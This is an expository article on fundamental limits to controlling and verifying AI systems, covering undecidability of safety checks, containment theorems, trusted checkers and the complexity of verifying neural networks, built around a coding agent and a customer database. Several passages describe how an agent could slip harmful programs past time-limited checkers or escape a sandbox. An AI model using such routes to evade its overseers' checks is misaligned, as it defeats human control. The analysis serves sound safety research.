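# Fundamental limits to controlling advanced AI systems, and what they imply for restricting designs and uses

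## What it means to control an AI system

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems doing what humans want and how to stop them doing harm. Some argue that, for certain systems, no method could ever do this completely. They appeal to fundamental limits, which better engineering cannot remove because they follow from logic, computation, information or physics. Where they can, they offer impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can do a stated task under stated assumptions. Others reply that the proofs concern extreme cases, that engineers can have guarantees if they restrict what they build and how people use it, or that nobody needs a guarantee. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by "control", which an ordinary case helps to clarify.

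A company might give an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools as well as answer questions) the job of writing programs and running them on the company's servers to fix faults, move data and build reports. The company's customer records are in a database on the same servers, and above all, the company wants the agent never to destroy them.

People worried about controlling advanced AI long before it existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote that a checkers program could already beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that people might understand such a machine too late for their criticism to matter, so they should check beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He also thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience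 are incompatible. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) claimed that controlling advanced AI is impossible. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorted several dozen theorems and conjectures from logic, economics and physics that might bear on that claim. By 2025 the subject was known as "limits to control", and HorizonOmega had scheduled a *Limits to Control Workshop* for 11 to 13 June at the University of Louisville. The announced participants included Yampolskiy, Anders Sandberg and Forrest Landry. Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits had a more sceptical title, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Landry argues with the workshop's co-organiser Remmelt Ellen that AI able to sustain itself without people would eventually escape any control.

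### Control and its neighbours

Brcic and Yampolskiy say that system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to reach the states that A desires. A system is any non-empty part of the universe, and a state is a condition of the universe. Remmelt Ellen uses the same definition in *Limits to Control*, a wiki entry of July 2025. Here A is the company, B is the agent, and the desired states are all those in which the records survive. Training, permissions and an off switch all count as influence. The definition doesn't require A's desires to be good, so a company that foolishly orders the agent to destroy its records still has control if the agent obeys. Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves.

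Alignment concerns the fit between the aims of the two parties. Brcic and Yampolskiy define a group of systems as aligned if each does at least as well when they all work together as it would if some acted only for themselves. More loosely, the agent is aligned if it pursues what the company wants. A system can be aligned without being under control, or the reverse. A well-aligned agent may wipe the records by mistake because an administrator gave it the wrong permissions, while a badly aligned one cannot wipe records it has no way to reach. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from failures in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts.

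Containment is one form of control, which removes an AI system's means of doing damage. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim for one: "System X can execute only whitelisted tools within its isolated environment." Such a claim depends on the design around the model and need not assume that the model would refuse to do damage.

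Oversight means inspecting a system's behaviour or outputs to judge or correct them. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) reserves "control" for measures that act before or during operation to prevent failure, such as a permission setting that blocks deletion, and uses "oversight" for detection, repair and review, such as an engineer reading yesterday's logs. Control without a person watching requires someone to have set the limits beforehand, while oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to notice when it has gone wrong. Oversight can prevent damage only if it is combined with some control, because an alarm is of little use to an engineer who cannot stop the program. The boundary between the two also depends on what is counted as part of the system. An engineer who approves every program before it runs can be described as an overseer outside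 the agent or as part of a single system that includes both, as Manheim and Homewood observe of a factory line with human quality control.

Verification, by contrast, establishes by proof or exhaustive check that a system has a stated property. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) uses the example that a program never escapes its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. One escape disproves this property at an identifiable moment, but no number of days without an escape proves it, so the company's sandbox may hold for years without anyone having verified it. If there are finitely many ways out and an engineer can list them, checking them all verifies the property, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the system actually running.

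### Four kinds of control, and the order to disobey

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, which differ in how closely the agent should follow the words of an order. He illustrates them with the ways a self-driving car might respond to "Please stop the car!" The same distinctions apply to the coding agent if a manager writes "Clear out the old customer records."

| Kind of control | The car | The coding agent |
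|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway | Deletes the records at once, although an audit of them is under way |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder | Waits for the audit to end, makes a backup, then deletes |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop | Infers that the manager wants disk space and moves the records to cheaper storage |
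| Delegated | Stops at a gym, without any command, because a workout would do the passenger good | Reorganises the company's data, without any request, in whatever way it calculates to be best |

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both safety and control with complete certainty under any of the four types of control. For explicit control, he offers a proof modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). A system given the order "Disobey!" violates it whether it obeys or disobeys. There is therefore an explicit command the system cannot follow, so complete explicit control is impossible.

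The reasoning about "disobey this order" is valid, but it establishes less than the thesis needs. Let S be the set of outcomes that count as carrying out an order. For "delete the log files", S contains every outcome in which the files are gone. For an impossible order, such as Yampolskiy's contrasting example of drawing a four-sided triangle, S is empty. For "disobey this order", S would have to contain exactly the outcomes that are not in S, and no such set exists. The order therefore doesn't describe any state of the world that the company wants and fails to get. If control means reaching a desired set of states, this case is not a failure of control.

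The paradox rules out total obedience as a design goal, because nobody can coherently specify a machine that carries out every order anyone might type. The company can still protect its customer records. If the agent's account has no right to delete the database, the database survives however the agent responds when the manager types "Disobey!" Brcic and Yampolskiy concede much of this in their survey, where they class the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions" and confine it to explicit control. They add that it applies equally to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over himself. The proof therefore doesn't show that AI is uniquely uncontrollable.

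Yampolskiy's case against the other kinds of control does not depend on the paradox and deserves more attention. He argues that a superintelligent adviser under delegated control would be useful only if its values improved on ours, but that as long as its values differ from ours we are neither in control nor safe. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither control nor safety. This is partly right, because an agent that departs from the wording of an order to serve the person who gave it has some discretion and can use it badly. But Yampolskiy also writes that increased autonomy is "synonymous with decreased safety", and his own car example contradicts this, since the car that takes the order literally and stops on the highway is more dangerous than the one that looks for the shoulder. He also accepts that a system that gives up some capability in exchange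 for some control could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He does not settle for that because he holds that partial safety is no safety when humanity's survival is in question. That is a judgement about how much certainty people should demand, and the "Disobey!" argument does not support it.

### Control of what?

Another repair is to define control more carefully. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on losing control of AI for seldom saying what control means. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states, so an order to disobey does not count as one.

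They then distinguish being "in control" in general from being in control of a particular goal. Let g be a goal and s a system for reaching it, where "system" covers any arrangement of people, machines and procedures. Their function f(g, s) is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. Someone is in control of g if f(g, s) = yes for some available s. So someone can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. In their example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered on time without controlling how each driver handles the truck.

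Here, control always means control of a particular goal. The company may be able to keep its records intact but have no reliable way to get faultless code from the same agent. Whether the company can control its agent therefore depends on the goal and on how reliably the company must achieve it. The company may not need to act on the agent at all. An offline backup, for example, protects the records however the agent behaves. Chin and colleagues also call someone "in control" in a general sense if they set only goals they can reliably achieve, but deny that anyone ever has absolute control, because goals can fail and equipment can break. On their account, everyone who controls anything does so without certainty, so Yampolskiy's demand for complete certainty looks more like an additional requirement than a definition of control.

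### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about impossibility often slide between statements of very different strength:

1. No method works for every system.
2. No method works for this system.
3. This system will do harm.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a result of the type "no method works for every system" in a setting close to the company's. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. Pérez-Acle shows that if every approval must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time, no rulebook can approve every program that never performs a forbidden action without also approving some that do. The proof is based on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Each rulebook fails on some program, which may differ from one rulebook to the next.

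Even if every method of control fails on some program, it does not follow that there is one program on which every method fails, and many programs are clearly not like that. Yampolskiy himself calls a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe fully controllable, because people can verify its source code. The closest to a counterexample is a program that Pérez-Acle describes, which searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. As of November 2026 the conjecture was open, so nobody could certify the program as safe, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it. The difficulty of certifying the program also does not make it likely to do harm, and it passes every test that Pérez-Acle reports, up to a million steps.

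Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, noticed a related ambiguity in the word "impossible". It can mean that there is a proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." Only a proof rules out methods that nobody has thought of yet, and only where its axioms hold.

Pérez-Acle's theorem is a worst-case result. It establishes what must hold for at least one case in a class, but not how common such cases are. Pérez-Acle states that the theorems do not show that deployed agents fail and give no probability of harm. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs led to the conclusion that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is mildly reassuring, but a capable agent does not write programs at random, and one trying to get a harmful program approved would look for the rare cases. Safety researchers care about worst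 cases for this reason. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the search for safety guarantees as a game against an ideal adversary.

Yampolskiy considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, on the ground that whoever could control that could control anything simpler. That is reasonable, but failure in the hardest case would leave open whether simpler systems can be controlled, a question he sets aside for future work. The survey is less careful when it concludes that proofs of "100% guarantees of safety" are impossible. Its first reason, the limits of deduction, applies to methods meant to work for every system and does not rule out a proof about a particular program. Its second reason, that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world, does apply to every machine, however simple. The survey also says that probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

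### Checkers and the scope of a safety claim

Suppose the company installs an automatic checker between the agent and the servers. Let P be the set of safe programs and A the set that the checker approves. The checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe program (A ⊆ P), though it may reject safe ones. It is complete if it approves every safe program (P ⊆ A). Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

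*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states as its main theorem that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and tractable (feasible to compute) at once. Even when a system is fixed and finite, so that a correct answer is computable in principle, the computation may be too long to carry out. The company can insist on soundness, give up completeness, and let the agent rewrite any program that the checker rejects. Whether the loss of completeness is small or ruinous depends on how many useful programs the checker rejects.

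The company can also narrow the question before anyone writes a checker. Safety scoping here means deciding in advance which designs and uses of AI are allowed, so that a safety claim need cover only those. The term is not settled, and related work uses others. Engineers use "operational design domain" for the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate and for which they argue that it is safe. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) extends that idea to general-purpose AI models and also uses the term "operational envelope". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists scope as one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. NVIDIA's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends that developers "restrict the scope and use of a model",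 for instance by limiting its inputs or its ability to set itself new sub-goals. Safety scoping covers both the conditions of use and the choice of what to build. The company might decide, for example, that its agent will work only on a read-only copy of the customer records and will write programs only in a restricted language that the checker can handle. Its safety claim would then have to hold only for that agent in that setting.

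## Why no procedure can judge the safety of every program

The company's checker has to predict from a program's text what the program will do. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can predict even something as simple as whether a program will ever stop. The theorems about checking AI for safety build on that proof, which takes only a few steps.

### The halting problem

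A program halts on an input if it finishes after finitely many steps. Otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input.

Suppose that someone has a procedure, Halts(p, x), that always finishes and correctly answers "yes" or "no" to the question whether program p halts on input x. Programs are text, so one program can take the text of another as its input, or even its own text. A programmer can therefore write a program G that takes any program p and does the following:

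1. Run Halts(p, p), to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "yes", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "no", stop.

When G runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts returns "yes" for this run and stops if Halts returns "no". Halts is wrong either way, so it fails on at least one case. The argument doesn't depend on how Halts works, so it applies to any AI system that runs as a program and to methods nobody has invented yet.

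Each candidate procedure has its own G, and anyone who sees the procedure's answer about G immediately knows what G does.

If a program halts, we can confirm this by running it and waiting. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs "confirmable" if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every member and never for a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The set of halting programs is confirmable, but the set of non-halting programs is not. If both were, we could solve the halting problem by running the two confirming procedures in alternation until one output yes.

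### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They suppose that a function, Harm, can decide for every program and input whether running the program would harm people. They then build a new program, HaltHarm, from an arbitrary program T and input I. HaltHarm runs T on I in isolation and afterwards carries out an explicitly harmful action, which in the company's case would be deleting the customer records.

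HaltHarm deletes the records if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who had Harm could therefore find out whether T halts on I by writing the matching HaltHarm and submitting its text to Harm, without running HaltHarm. This would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do in general, so a universal harm detector cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containment is "incomputable". They define containment by a function that allows a program to run if and only if it does no harm, so the function must be both sound, blocking every harmful program, and complete, allowing every harmless one. They prove that no checker can be both for all programs. A gatekeeper that blocks every doubtful program does not meet their definition, even if it never allows a harmful one, because it also blocks some harmless ones. They accept that approximate methods might work in practice, at best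 with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. If the checker is sound, those errors can all be rejections of harmless programs, which inconvenience the company but don't destroy any of its records.

Others have stated the result much more broadly. The Max Planck Society titled its press announcement *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Haider writes in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that Gödel's theorem, the halting problem and similar results "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". Yampolskiy is more careful here and notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

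The reduction also works for many properties other than harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Always finishing is a semantic property, but containing a while loop is a property of the program's text that a simple search can check.

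To see why the theorem holds, suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything visible lacks the property in question. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) Let q be a program that has the property. Now build a program that silently runs T on I and, if T halts, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when T halts on I, so a procedure that could detect the property would solve the halting problem.

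### Which rules can evidence confirm?

Even when a problem is undecidable, a procedure may still be able to confirm every "yes" case or every "no" case. For example, running a program and waiting will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 shows which of these two kinds of case can be confirmed for three rules that a company might give its agent. The table's answers are about a general procedure that eventually confirms every case of that kind and never errs. People may still be able to settle individual cases.

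| Rule | Example | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The program never deletes the customer database | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | The program publishes the same report whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
| Response | The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

Someone can confirm that a program violates the safety rule by running it in isolation until it attempts the deletion. But no procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies, as a construction used by Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A program that runs a computation M and then deletes the database complies exactly if M never halts, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that never halts.

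Confidentiality is harder to judge because no procedure can confirm compliance in every case, or violation in every case. Suppose a program runs M silently and publishes the secret if M halts. It keeps the secret if and only if M never halts, so confirming compliance would require knowing that M will never halt. For violations, Pérez-Acle uses a program that publishes "0" immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs M first and publishes "0" only when M has finished. If M halts, the two reports are identical. If M never halts, one report reads "0" and the other stays blank forever, which reveals the secret. To confirm the leak, an observer would have to know that the blank report will stay blank. The result assumes that the observer has no clock and cannot tell a stopped program from a slow one.

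For similar reasons, no procedure can check the response rule for every program. A program might handle request number n by running M for n steps and answering only if M has not yet halted. It answers every request if and only if M never halts. Another program might finish running M before it answers any request, so it violates the rule if and only if M never halts.

Theorem 2 covers rules about visible behaviour in general. One side of such a rule can be confirmed exactly when a machine can list finite records of behaviour such that every program on that side eventually matches one of them and no program on the other side ever does. For example, a finite record can show that a program deleted the database, and nothing the program does later can change that fact. No finite record can show that a program never deletes the database, because the next step may be the deletion.

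A program that runs forever and does nothing visible shows which side of a rule cannot be fully confirmed. Any program that has done nothing so far looks just like this silent program, so no procedure can confirm every program on the silent program's side of the rule. Under a ban on deletion, the silent program complies, so no procedure can confirm every case of compliance. If the rule is instead a duty to answer, the silent program breaks it, and the cases that cannot all be confirmed are violations.

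Pérez-Acle therefore advises requiring, where possible, something that the program visibly does. For example, the company could require each program to make a backup before its first write to the database. A finite record can confirm that the program did this on a given input. The program might still delete records later, but the company could recover them if the program had no access to the backup.

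### The Goldbach program

For example, nobody can yet confirm that Pérez-Acle's program based on Goldbach's conjecture is compliant. It goes through the even numbers above 2 in order and looks for two primes that add up to each, such as 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3 and 8 = 3 + 5. Every check finishes because each number has finitely many pairs to try. The program moves on to the next number if it finds a pair, and performs the forbidden action if it doesn't.

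Proving the program safe therefore means proving the conjecture. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as an open problem on 4 December 2026. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Pérez-Acle's million-step test got as far as 2,000,004. The same test caught a control program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001. The test can therefore find only violations that occur before it ends.

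An open conjecture is a weaker obstacle than an impossibility result because it may later be settled, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This conjecture about the distribution of primes has an equivalent form that a program could test by checking whole numbers one at a time for a counterexample. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. The proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A program that did harm only on finding a counterexample was safe all along, but nobody could have certified it at the start of that month, whereas the company could have let it run by the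 end.

### Gödel's theorem and trusted checkers

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, of 1931, implies that even a very good set of axioms would not allow a proof of safety for every safe program. Roughly, the theorem is that any consistent system of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it can express basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs.

If a proof system proves only true statements, there is at least one safe program whose safety it cannot prove. Otherwise, a machine could confirm every safe program by listing the system's proofs one after another, which Theorem 1 rules out.

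Pérez-Acle describes a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because the program would find it and become unsafe, and a sound rulebook never certifies an unsafe program. So the search never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. A longer rulebook also leaves some safe program uncertified, and that program need only be longer than the rulebook's verifier by a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four sound certifiers by adding between 938 and 949 characters to each certifier's code.

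Even so, people who know that the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe. They can add the rulebook's soundness as a new axiom and certify the program, although the enlarged rulebook will fail to certify another safe program. Gödel's theorem limits each fixed system, but it does not identify any program whose safety no system can prove. The theorem also has little to do with paradoxical orders. Gödel's unprovable statements are coherent, unlike "Disobey this order", which Haider compares to them.

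Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, examine what follows when people trust a checker. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution, it can solve the same case with some non-zero probability.

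They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version, A is an AI system that always finishes and judges whether programs halt. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A answers "halts", and halts otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "halts", because the program would then loop forever. So the program halts. An engineer who trusts A can use this argument to prove that the program halts, but A can never give that answer. A fuller version of the proof covers systems that use randomness or may not finish.

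Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to programs that might enter harmful states, provided that A always finishes and does not enter such states itself. Giving up perfect accuracy doesn't help much either. They show that if a system states probabilities and must come within 0.25 of the truth, it must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99. If developers retrain A to handle that program, someone can use the retrained system to write a new program that it can't handle.

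This limits our ability to hand every safety judgement to one trusted checker, but only narrowly. Under this definition, a system lacks "human-level reasoning" if it misses a single program, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The engineer's advantage also depends entirely on A being accurate, because the engineer's proof fails if it isn't. A system that could write out its reasoning might even give the same conditional argument, "if I am accurate, this program halts", without being able to issue the unconditional verdict. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

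### How much of this applies to AI?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so a single pass always finishes. A language model producing an answer of limited length makes a limited number of passes, so the whole answer always finishes too, and the halting problem does not arise. Checking every possible input to a large model would take far too much computation, but that is a different difficulty from undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* accepts that people can check even a general AI system at a single fixed instant, but finds a further obstacle when the system changes itself.

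An agent that writes and runs code is closer to the setting of the theorems, because its programs can contain loops, call other programs and store intermediate results. Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for applying the main results: the agent submits code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed bound on running time; the rule concerns visible behaviour; and every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check. The company's agent meets all three if it writes ordinary Python without a time limit and the checker must certify that each program will never delete the database. A time limit, or a language that cannot express every computation, would break the first condition. Even where all three conditions hold, the theorems limit only the checker's ability to sort every program the agent could submit.

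To extend the argument to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any computation, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that the machine's language contains at least one operation that harms people. From these assumptions they infer that nobody can compute whether the machine will do harm.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge rejected the inference in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers want to know about particular programs. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, and researchers have formally verified an operating system. CSER adds that developers could build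 an AI that surpasses people at all the tasks they routinely face but doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

CSER is right about the logic, and its case can be made stronger, because even a system that runs arbitrary programs may be provably safe in a particular respect. A Python interpreter can carry out any computation, but if it runs under an account with no access to the customer database, an engineer can establish that it won't delete the records without predicting what any program will compute. The engineer only has to verify the permissions and the software that enforces them. The undecidability result requires both arbitrary computation and a harmful operation that the computation can trigger, so it doesn't apply if either is removed.

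Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. This may be true, but computability theory cannot settle which restrictions would leave an AI useful. Their claim is strongest for a system that acts widely in the world, because many combinations of ordinary actions can cause harm and there is no single operation to remove. CSER grants that complex programs can have unintended consequences. Its advice to write code that is easy to verify also suits hand-written software better than neural networks, whose numerical weights come from training.

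### Random programs and hostile ones

The company might not care much about the theorems if hard cases were rare among the programs that agents actually write. Pérez-Acle looked for hard cases by generating 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, or 2.2 million in all. A test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden action by then.

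Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and their median first violation came between steps 2 and 6, depending on program length. Short tests missed more unsafe programs as programs grew longer. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. At 24 instructions, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across the whole sample, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

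Longer tests for confidentiality eventually permitted no programs that leaked the secret, but they still rejected a small share of programs that kept it, at most 0.37% at any test length. In the tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless report for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one copy of the report was longer than the other, so the two looked different.

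These numbers describe programs drawn uniformly at random, and Pérez-Acle warns that another distribution would give other rates. Code from a capable agent is longer than 24 instructions, and someone who wants a harmful program to pass can choose one whose violation comes after the test ends. Such programs may also pass without the agent intending it. If the company uses a time-limited test and lets the agent revise each rejected program until one passes, the process favours any program that passes, including harmful ones whose violations come late. With a sound checker, the company could allow unlimited revisions without this risk.

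## What becomes checkable when programs are restricted

The theorems based on the halting problem limit checkers that must handle every possible program. Engineers can avoid those limits by building only the kinds of system they know how to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and they advise developers to build a guarantee of alignment into the design from the start.

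### Halting systems built from checked parts

One construction begins with a finite set of models and operations that engineers have already proved to have some desired property. The operations must also preserve the property when they combine parts that have it. Any system assembled from these parts in finitely many steps then has the property too, and there are infinitely many such systems. The main example is halting. Every layer of an ordinary neural network halts, so a stack of finitely many layers also halts.

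Melo and colleagues stress that a system that halts may still be misaligned. To define alignment, they assume a judge, a function J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. If every input is L bits long, there are 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, and a checker can run the network on each one and apply J to the result. Alignment is then decidable, but the check is hopelessly slow, because even a 40-character input (320 bits) has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

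Filtering a network's outputs takes less work than verifying the network itself. The judge checks each output before release, and if the output fails, the system releases a substitute that is known to pass. For instance, a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might produce 1.3. A final step that changes any number below 0 to 0 and any number above 1 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the network computed. The filter adds some running time and may reduce accuracy.

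All this depends on having a judge that can be computed and always finishes. Such a judge is easy to build for checking that a number falls within a range, but hard to build for the company's agent, because the agent's outputs are programs. A judge that could tell, for every Python program, whether the program would ever delete the customer records would be the universal checker that cannot exist. The company therefore has to restrict the programs as well as the model that writes them. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. A judge that meets these requirements may still test for the wrong thing.

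An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never stop, even though each call does. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the agent a utility function in which the penalty for running time eventually outweighs any reward. The counter guarantees halting, but the utility function does so only if the agent maximises it, and whether an AI system pursues the objective it was given is the problem they set out to solve.

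They also claim that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true if inputs have a fixed length, but Pérez-Acle shows that it can be false otherwise. For example, a program might take a number n and output 1 if a computation M halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but no procedure can decide for every M whether the program always outputs 0. Engineers therefore have to limit the length of the inputs as well as the running time.

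Some guarantees don't require the model to halt. The filter can ensure that the system never releases an output the judge rejects, even if the model runs forever, because then the system releases nothing. The model does have to halt if the rule also requires the system to give an answer.

### The price of a time limit

Suppose the company stops every program after T steps. It can then decide whether a program would delete the records in that time by running it on an isolated copy of the system for T steps. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that a checker that is always right cannot do much better than this in the worst case. Given such a checker D, someone can write a program that does the following:

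1. Run D on this program's own text, with the limit T.
2. If D answers "safe", perform the forbidden action.
3. If D answers "unsafe", stop without doing anything.

If D answered early enough for the program to act on the answer, it would be wrong. Since D is never wrong, it must take so long that the program reaches its limit of T steps first. If the program can simulate D with a constant slowdown factor c, D must take at least about T/c steps. The program stays short because its length grows only with the logarithm of T. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers on such programs, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran each program for the whole limit was always right.

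A company that lets programs run for an hour therefore cannot expect a quick check that is always right. With about as much computation as an always-correct check would need, it could run each program under a monitor that blocks any deletion. A faster check is possible if it may sometimes answer "don't know", since the theorem applies only to checkers that decide every case correctly.

Limiting memory also makes safety decidable. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2<sup>m</sup> states. A program that runs for more than 2<sup>m</sup> steps without outside input must return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so it will never do anything it hasn't done by then. But an always-correct checker needs on the order of 2<sup>m</sup> steps for some programs. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping systems to something like 2<sup>80</sup> possibilities, which they call tractable, in contrast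 to 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>. One computer checking a billion possibilities a second would need about 38 million years to get through 2<sup>80</sup>, so even at this size engineers need a faster method than checking every possibility.

### How hard it is to check a neural network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> on-off patterns. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, as Großmann recounts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026). A violation is therefore quick to confirm once found, but no method finds violations quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

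*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves a matching result for policies, which are rules that map inputs to actions. Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. A fast test for perfect safety would therefore also identify such formulas quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

Yao extends the result to checkers that tolerate an error rate smaller than the smallest non-zero rate the policy could have. For a policy with m-bit inputs that all count equally, the smallest non-zero rate is 2<sup>−m</sup>, so tolerating less than that means tolerating no errors. Yao nevertheless concludes that verifying an error rate of one in a billion is intractable for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem doesn't support this, because with inputs of 30 bits or more, one in a billion is larger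 than 2<sup>−m</sup> and the theorem no longer applies.

Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, can be much harder to check. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study simplified transformers that read inputs of any length and in which each position attends to only one other. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. If accepting an input stands for producing a forbidden output, this is the problem of deciding whether the transformer is safe. Under standard assumptions, every algorithm for it needs double exponential time in the worst case, roughly 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the size of the transformer's description.

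The difficulty arises because a small transformer can reject every text except very long ones. One of their examples is a transformer that accepts only texts listing the sixteen binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, which it can check by comparing each entry with the one before. Extending this idea, they construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2<sup>n</sup> symbols. For n = 10, that is a number with 309 digits.

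No deployed model could read such a text, because every deployed model has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A fixed window removes this difficulty, though checking the model can still be NP-hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot count so high and may be easier to verify. They report that tools for verifying simpler networks have improved substantially over the past decade, but that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

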